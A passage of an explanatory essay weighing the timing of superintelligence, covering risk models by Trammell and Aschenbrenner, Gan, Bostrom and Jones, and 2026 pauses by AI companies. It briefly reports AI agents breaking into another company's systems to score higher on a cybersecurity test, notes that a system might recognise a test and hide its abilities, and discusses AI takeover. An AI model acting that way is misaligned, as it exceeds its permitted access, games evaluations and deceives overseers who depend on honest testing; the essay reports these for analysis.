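McAleese compared this with the state risks, the dangers that build up while humanity waits. Ord gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about a 1 in 1,000 chance each of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. Natural pandemics and other natural dangers add little more. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove some 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks, humanity could wait a thousand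 years without accumulating much state risk. By his figures the total would be about 3%, which is small next to 50% but larger than Aaronson's Faust parameter.

The case for speed therefore depends on dangerous new technologies. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. Together they come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence might help humanity handle all of them, so if it came first, people would face only the danger from AI. If it came last, they would have to survive the other technologies and then AI as well. McAleese replies that hurrying would also leave less time to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit.

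The best time to build advanced AI depends on how much risk each year of delay adds and removes, so the similarity between 8% and 10% makes the case for speed look stronger than it is. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk adds less than a tenth of a percentage point per year of delay, while McAleese expects a year of safety research to remove a whole percentage point. On these figures, waiting is still much better.

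But the danger might not be spread evenly. If most of it came in the five years after engineered pathogens became cheap and easy to make, it could add more than 1.5 points a year, and having a safe AI before then would be worth some extra risk in launching it. McAleese concludes that another year of delay might still reduce total risk, though he would not extend the delay for centuries. He would rather slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach known as differential technological development.

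His one-point figure dates from 2022 and may have changed since. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that today's AI models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Faster safety research makes each year of waiting more valuable at first, but it also means that waiting stops being worthwhile sooner.

### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a conclusion that is friendlier to speed, by considering technology as a whole. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends on how advanced technology is. Some levels are more dangerous than others, and a civilisation that keeps developing has to pass through all of them. Writing A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level, they rewrite cumulative risk as a sum over levels instead of years:

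$$H = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

Cumulative risk depends partly on how long the civilisation spends at each level of development. For example, a stretch with a hazard of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to cumulative risk if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if it lasts 25.

People living through the faster version might well think it was more dangerous because they would reach the worst levels sooner, but they would also leave them sooner. If technology never becomes safe enough for cumulative risk to stay finite, extinction is certain with or without a temporary burst of growth.

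All this assumes that higher levels of technology will eventually be safer, and the paper suggests that growing wealth could bring this about. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying to detect new diseases. The hazard rate could therefore rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. The standard example is pollution, which tends to get worse as countries industrialise and better once they can afford to clean up.

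Whether wealth has a strong enough effect depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is θ in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if θ is above one. In their simulation with θ at 1.5, 2% annual growth and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today, the hazard rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%.

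In that simulation, a sudden ten-year advance in all technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. The case against stopping forever is much stronger, since permanent stagnation would reduce that chance from 65% to zero.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

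Growth can be too fast because of transition risk. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power. If the power is one, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves how long it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is two, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard for half as long, so the total risk doubles. The hazard might rise this steeply if researchers who run several dangerous experiments at once have less chance to learn from each.

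A good policy response could change the result, because some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works as well for ten laboratories as for one. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so running experiments at the same time does not save money on it, and the authors consider the overall effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous. The 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that the safest growth rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

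### Whether this applies to AI alone

Some people have used the paper to argue for building AI faster. *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 post in the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens the time we are exposed to the risks. It concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all."

That does not follow from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, which is about speeding up everything together. They give an example of how speeding up one technology can be disastrous. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is a dangerous technology and x measures how much of its danger safeguards have yet to remove. The safeguards improve on their own schedule:

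$$x_t = (1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k$$

With k at 0.5, the hazard falls quickly enough that cumulative risk comes to 2, which gives humanity a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. With k at 1.5, the technology advances faster than its safeguards, so cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Freezing the technology, with k at 0, would give a 37% chance. This is the best of the three options because the safeguards keep improving while the technology stands still.

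Which model fits AI better depends partly on what AI would speed up. If it accelerated research in every field equally, including the research that makes AI safe, the result about all technology would be a reasonable guide. But AI might help people design a pathogen much sooner than it helps them test and distribute a vaccine, and the time needed to negotiate a treaty might hardly change.

Even a perfectly balanced acceleration would have to be worth the risk of building the AI that causes it. In the simulation, an AI that delivered the ten-year leap would improve humanity's chance of survival only if its own extinction risk were below about 1.1%. For an AI that took the world past every remaining danger at once, the limit would be 35%. Both figures assume that the simulation's original hazard doesn't already include the danger from AI. So the paper could support building a fairly dangerous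 AI, but only if that AI would end most of the other dangers.

Gan's model, which separates AI's state hazard from its step hazard, shows more directly how a delay could make AI safer. Slowing down without doing anything else increases the total hazard, because it adds to the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. This agrees with the argument for speed. But a delay could lower the total if a company uses the extra time for safety research.

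In the policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops AI at the original speed. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a year's delay cuts the share the company needs for its planned research from half to an eighth. If it also puts the freed computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is somewhat less productive than expected. These numbers rest on forecasters' judgements, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which might not always mean extinction. Still, they show that starting later can be much safer even if development is just as fast once it begins.

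Another problem, raised by a commenter in the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high, stopping before the peak might be safer than crossing it. At 0.1% a year, a stagnant world would take about 1,400 years to reach the 75% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development in Gan's scenario. Stagnation would still be fatal eventually, but people could spend several centuries looking for a safer way past the peak.

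In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict safety rules sooner. They do not present their work as a case against regulating AI. They assume that governments will choose roughly the right rules, and they acknowledge that bad policy could cancel or reverse the benefit of growth.

### Doubts about the time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity might be passing through a "time of perils", in which it can already destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. If so, the danger could fall sharply within a few centuries, and surviving until then could secure a very long future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. He points out that people who think extinction risk is high usually blame new technology, and that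 future technology will be even more powerful.

He considers several reasons to expect the danger to fall. Humanity might grow wiser, but he finds this argument too vague to support the enormous drop in risk required. People might settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids but probably not from a superintelligent AI that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument, but he criticises Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of danger. Engineered pandemics and AI come from technology, and people could consume less without making either one safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model addresses this by letting technology raise the hazard directly. His other objection, that governments may not spend on safety even when they can afford it, is harder to answer. Every country benefits when another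 pays to prevent extinction, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others, and politicians facing an election in two years have little reason to protect people who will live two centuries from now.

These doubts greatly reduce the value of surviving any one danger. If extinction risk stays at r per century, humanity can expect (1 − r)/r further centuries. That is 99 centuries at 1%, but only four at 20%. The table gives some of Thorstad's results for the benefit, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

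| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The same action is worth 1,600 times as much in the bottom left corner of the table as in the right-hand column. If the perils last 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before they end, so the safety that would follow adds very little to the action's value.

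Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds total extinction risk to a calculation by two biosecurity researchers, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They had considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, the programme saves a year of human life for between 12.5 cents and $5. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. It rises because most of the future people counted as saved from a plague would never be born, since something else would have ended humanity first.

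The same reasoning applies to AI. The more dangerous the world is without it, the fewer generations are likely to follow even if an AI catastrophe is avoided. Evidence of high background risk therefore weakens the case for spending heavily to remove the danger from AI alone, at least for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. It also strengthens the case for anything that could remove all the dangers together.

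Supporters of AI often hope that it would end the "time of perils", the current period of high extinction risk. Thorstad mentions that advanced AI might do this, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he leaves the subject aside as too large for his paper. Binder assumes something similar, since a safe launch in the model ends all danger forever.

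The decision depends heavily on that assumption. For example, an AI might carry a 50% extinction risk of its own in a world that otherwise faces a 20% risk every century. If a safe launch ended all other danger, humanity would be more likely to survive with the AI than without it over any period longer than about three centuries. If a safe launch only halved the other danger, to 10% per century, the period would have to be nearly six centuries. If it left the other danger unchanged, building the AI would never make survival more likely. Someone concerned only with the next hundred years would refuse to build it in all three cases.

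## The view that saving people now alive can justify a higher extinction risk

Almost everyone now alive will die of illness or old age, and a comparison of extinction risks leaves those deaths out. Bostrom focuses on them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease may have only months to live without a bypass. The operation could kill them, but success would give them many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, how quickly the patient is getting worse and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

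The disease in this analogy stands for all causes of death, which together kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom expects superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, so each year of delay would lead to a great many deaths.

The working paper, labelled version 1.0, is deliberately narrow. It counts only people who already exist and sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

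### The launch-or-never model

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. If nobody ever launches it, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If x is the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

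$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

The break-even risk is so high because a successful launch would make the average remaining life 35 times as long. If AI cured some diseases but not ageing, and people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be only 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the risk would rise to 67%.

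A launch with a risk just below 97% would almost certainly kill everyone, and it would raise the average only because of the small chance of an enormous gain. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, pointed out that in the model, this gamble is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter found the certain killing horrible and the gamble worse, because the gamble would probably leave no future generations.

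Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model only calculates the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and it does not account for how the benefits are distributed or whether a thousandth year of life is worth as much as a fortieth. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were equally good.

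### Waiting for safer AI

The second model lets the launch risk fall as safety research advances. It works like Binder's launch rule in the previous section, but the cost of waiting is that individuals die before the launch. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1400) and k the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

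$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%. People should then wait eight months to launch an AI that starts at a 20% risk and about nine years to launch one that starts at 50%. They should launch one that starts at 5% immediately.

In the model, an early launch is best when research is either very fast or very slow. If research halves the risk every year, an AI that starts with a 50% risk is ready to launch in less than four years. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch at once. Häggström draws attention to the most extreme case, in which research makes no progress and an immediate launch is best at a 95% risk.

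Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions about what people want. The table applies his formulas to an AI whose risk starts at 50%, with research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk at launch | Years of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 19% | 9.4 |
| The future counts for 3% less with each year | 15% | 11.3 |
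| Life after a launch is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 |
| Each extra year adds less value than the last | 21% | 8.4 |

Discounting the future favours waiting because it shrinks the value of living for centuries but hardly changes how bad it is to die soon. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, the launch risk in this example should be no higher than 34%, because a better life also gives people more reason to make sure they get it.

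The last row represents risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom's main estimate, taken from health economics, implies that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. That is enough to make someone refuse the coin flip, but it lowers the break-even risk in the launch-or-never model only from 97% to 93%. If doubling a lifespan made it just 1.07 times as valuable, the break-even risk would be 30%. So the high break-even risk depends on people placing considerable value on their second, fifth and tenth centuries of life, which nobody has lived through.

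### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom suspects safety research will advance fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that.

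If he is right, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years after building the system but before deploying it widely. It may even be worth hurrying to reach that stage, so he sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests could help decide how long the pause should last. In one version of the model, the finished system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time. By the first test, safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, so the average is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Developers should therefore launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after a run of failures. These tests are crude, since they can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also leaves out the possibility that a system recognises a test and hides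 its abilities, which was one of Häggström's reasons for distrusting such tests.

The recommendation to build the system quickly is dangerous if the company doesn't also follow the recommendation to wait before launching it. Hurrying to build the system leaves less time for research beforehand, and launching it immediately would miss the period when research is most productive. Competition makes this a real possibility. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

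### Individual mortality and extinction risk

This view can justify so much risk mainly because it measures the danger of waiting by the chance that a given person dies, which is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. Binder's rule instead uses the chance that humanity goes extinct before the launch, perhaps 0.1% a year. The table compares the launch risk that each approach allows.

| Launch risk removed by research each year | Launch when individuals' deaths count | Launch when only extinction counts |
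| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | at 69% risk | at 9% risk |
| 10% | at 19% risk | at 1% risk |
| 50% | at 3% risk | at 0.1% risk |

In the middle row, the AI starts at a 50% risk. If individuals' deaths count, people should launch it after about nine years, and the total chance of extinction would be about 19%. If only extinction counts, they should wait 38 years, and the chance would be less than 5%. But in Bostrom's model, about 61% of the people alive today would have died by then, and the longer wait would reduce the average life expectancy of everyone alive today from about 910 years to 565.

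However, the 2.5% figure overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If 62 million of eight billion people die each year, the real death rate is about 0.8%. The model uses a constant rate that gives the right average lifespan, but death rates rise with age, and most people now alive are far from old. The death rate would rise during a long wait as today's population aged. At 0.8%, the same formula gives about 6%, rather than 19%, as the risk at which to launch. That is still several times the risk that the extinction comparison allows, but the gap is much smaller than the model suggests.

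The gap would shrink further if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see the launch. A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others suggested cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but he thinks longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He wrote that even this perspective would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively.

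### Wealth and longer lives in Jones's model

Economic research had already suggested that longer lives could justify much more risk than greater wealth could. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) first considers only gains in wealth. In its model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and society decides how many years to run it. Jones says he made up the risk figure.

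He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. That risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The value of a year of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, so eventually they should turn the AI off. How soon depends again on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

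| θ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values θ took, because the break-even ratio would be five and a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds even less tolerance for risk in a scenario where extinction risk grows along with consumption. The planner then accepts only small long-run risks, even when θ is around one or below.

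These results change if AI also improves health. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are in the same units as the lives at risk. In his fuller model, even people with θ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved the death rate. The lowest limit in that model, about 2%, assumes that AI does not reduce mortality, as the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* notes. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends far more on AI's potential to extend lives than on its potential to make people richer.

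The model also changes if a pause can make AI safer. Houlden explored this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) and posted a correction to the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, pausing is sometimes the best choice.

Caring only about people now alive is also a reason to spend heavily on making AI safer. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk would materialise over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, provided the spending worked. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even when it places no value on future generations. The published version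 compares such spending with the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

### Future generations and what people want

Many of Bostrom's critics reject the decision to count only existing people. On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to stay alive and don't mind killing others to do so. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

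Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider this the correct view overall. He thinks it might be one component of a more plausible view, like a party in a "moral parliament" of ethical theories, and that it helps to work out what each component implies separately. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which also counts future generations.

The reply is reasonable, but the component gives very different advice once another is added. A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research removing a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the launch risk would fall from about 19% to 6%. (The reader also found an error in one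 of the paper's tables: a wait given as 14.3 years should be about 31.4.)

People may also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might accept an earlier one for hers. He added that AI could help people understand the world. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end matters, but said it belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. Häggström notes that the argument about relatives covers only people alive today.

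Häggström thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He argues that telling them they are confused about their own preferences would be paternalistic, and he doesn't favour paternalism that gives people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

A commenter more sympathetic to Bostrom doubted that people care so much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, voters put cheap fuel ahead of the climate, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is good evidence that few people value future generations as highly as themselves, but the reader's calculation requires far less, since a sacrifice of 10% is enough to delay the launch by a decade.

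Several commenters also worried about outcomes worse than death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's formulas, life after a successful launch is always worth living, so they cannot represent a long life that people would rather not have.

### The old and the young

Even among people now alive, the best launch date depends heavily on how long each person can expect to live. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who can expect to live ten more years should want the launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years, until the risk is 13%.

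Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich countries but still have fewer years left to live.

Bostrom considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so everyone should wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem unappealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

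All of this assumes that everyone would receive the treatments. A LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk in the launch-or-never model would drop from 97% to about 1 in 78,000. Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits most outside the paper's scope, but the case for accepting a high risk on behalf of the poor and the sick depends on whether they would get the treatments.

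### Use as policy advice

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a misaligned AI might arrive before they publish the rest of the analysis.

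Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the nautical slogan as general support for speeding up AI, and retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom conceded this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work. The wording of his abstract makes this easier, because its first sentence compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification, and the restriction to existing people doesn't appear until the second. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in February 2026.

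The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives Häggström nightmares, but he had a similar worry about an earlier argument of Bostrom's that pointed in the opposite direction. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that literally.

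## The view that there are better options than racing or abstaining

Even if never building advanced AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that people should build it as fast as they can. When every option carries some risk, people still have to rank them, and here there are more than two. In Binder's model, suppose that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and that the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth of its value each year. Never launching then leads to extinction eventually, launching today carries a 50% chance of it, and launching after ten years carries a chance of about 19%, including the risk during the wait.

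Bostrom counts the deaths that occur during any delay but still often recommends a short pause before deployment. Others want to wait much longer, or build different things first.

### What supporters of a ban want

The objection that abstaining is dangerous is strongest against people who would never build advanced AI, but none of the best-known proposals is for a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition until most scientists agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

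Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to permanent abstention. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published on their book's website, has no end date and aims to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". But they appear to want superintelligence eventually. A 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes the report and criticizes the book for not conveying this.

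Anyone who follows the strict no-creation rule would have to abstain forever, because no amount of safety research will bring the risk to exactly zero. Dario Amodei concedes that the risk can't be eliminated in a November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Most supporters of a ban could accept that, but they disagree with him about how long doing so will take.

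### Delays of weeks or months

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. OpenAI paused its training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident helped persuade Amodei that companies should improve their models more slowly, as he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers far more, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

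On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment.

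Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep looking for better training methods, with help from their existing models, and use those methods when the run begins.

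They mainly lose the new model's help with research for six weeks. If that help would make their research 6% faster, for example, they would lose about two and a half days of progress.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares these measures. Its 37-day and 126-day figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the rest come from Lifland.

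| Measure | Modelled delay |
| --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |

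A waiting period has more effect than delaying a single training run because it applies to every new model. But researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind the new one. Even a 60-day wait would therefore gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he had been too generous and should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

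*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six weeks will also have been useful if a hundred more people working on safety make the next model less dangerous, even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace earlier in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

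Delays this short add very little background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a 126-day delay adds about a 1 in 2,900 chance of extinction. A delay looks worse to someone who mainly wants to save people now alive, since about 21 million people die every 126 days, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, postponing superintelligence until 2040. At the same hazard rate, waiting 14 years would add about 1.4 percentage points of extinction risk, so the delay would have to reduce extinction risk from AI by at least roughly that much to lower the total risk.

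Governments could make companies slow down, but no American law yet lets the federal government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Amodei wants it to be able to block the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and to let an agency extend the waiting period. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on capability growth, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That could be too late if Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is right that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

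### A pause until AI is safe

A conditional pause offers protection if safety research takes longer than expected. In 2023, Barten and Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, proposed that governments ban the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Development could continue only after regulators were convinced that a particular model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Companies have since passed GPT-4, so a pause today would start from a much more capable level.

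*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a more detailed plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train AI models. It would forbid training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps computers perform, and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

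To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate specialised AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include:

- a record, over several years, of researchers successfully solving alignment problems
- a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
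- strong controls on misuse
- a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that it could expose secrets to inspectors and help authoritarian governments. They expect the current race to concentrate power even more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

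Asteroids and existing nuclear weapons would remain a danger throughout their halt. Whether that is acceptable depends on the background risk. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10%. Suppose that this is the risk of launching today and that a safe launch would end all other danger. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 20-year halt would make extinction less likely if it cut the launch risk to below about 8%. With a background risk of 1% a year, a 20-year halt would make extinction more likely regardless of how much safety research was done, because the wait alone would carry an 18% risk.

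### Narrow AI and a joint international project

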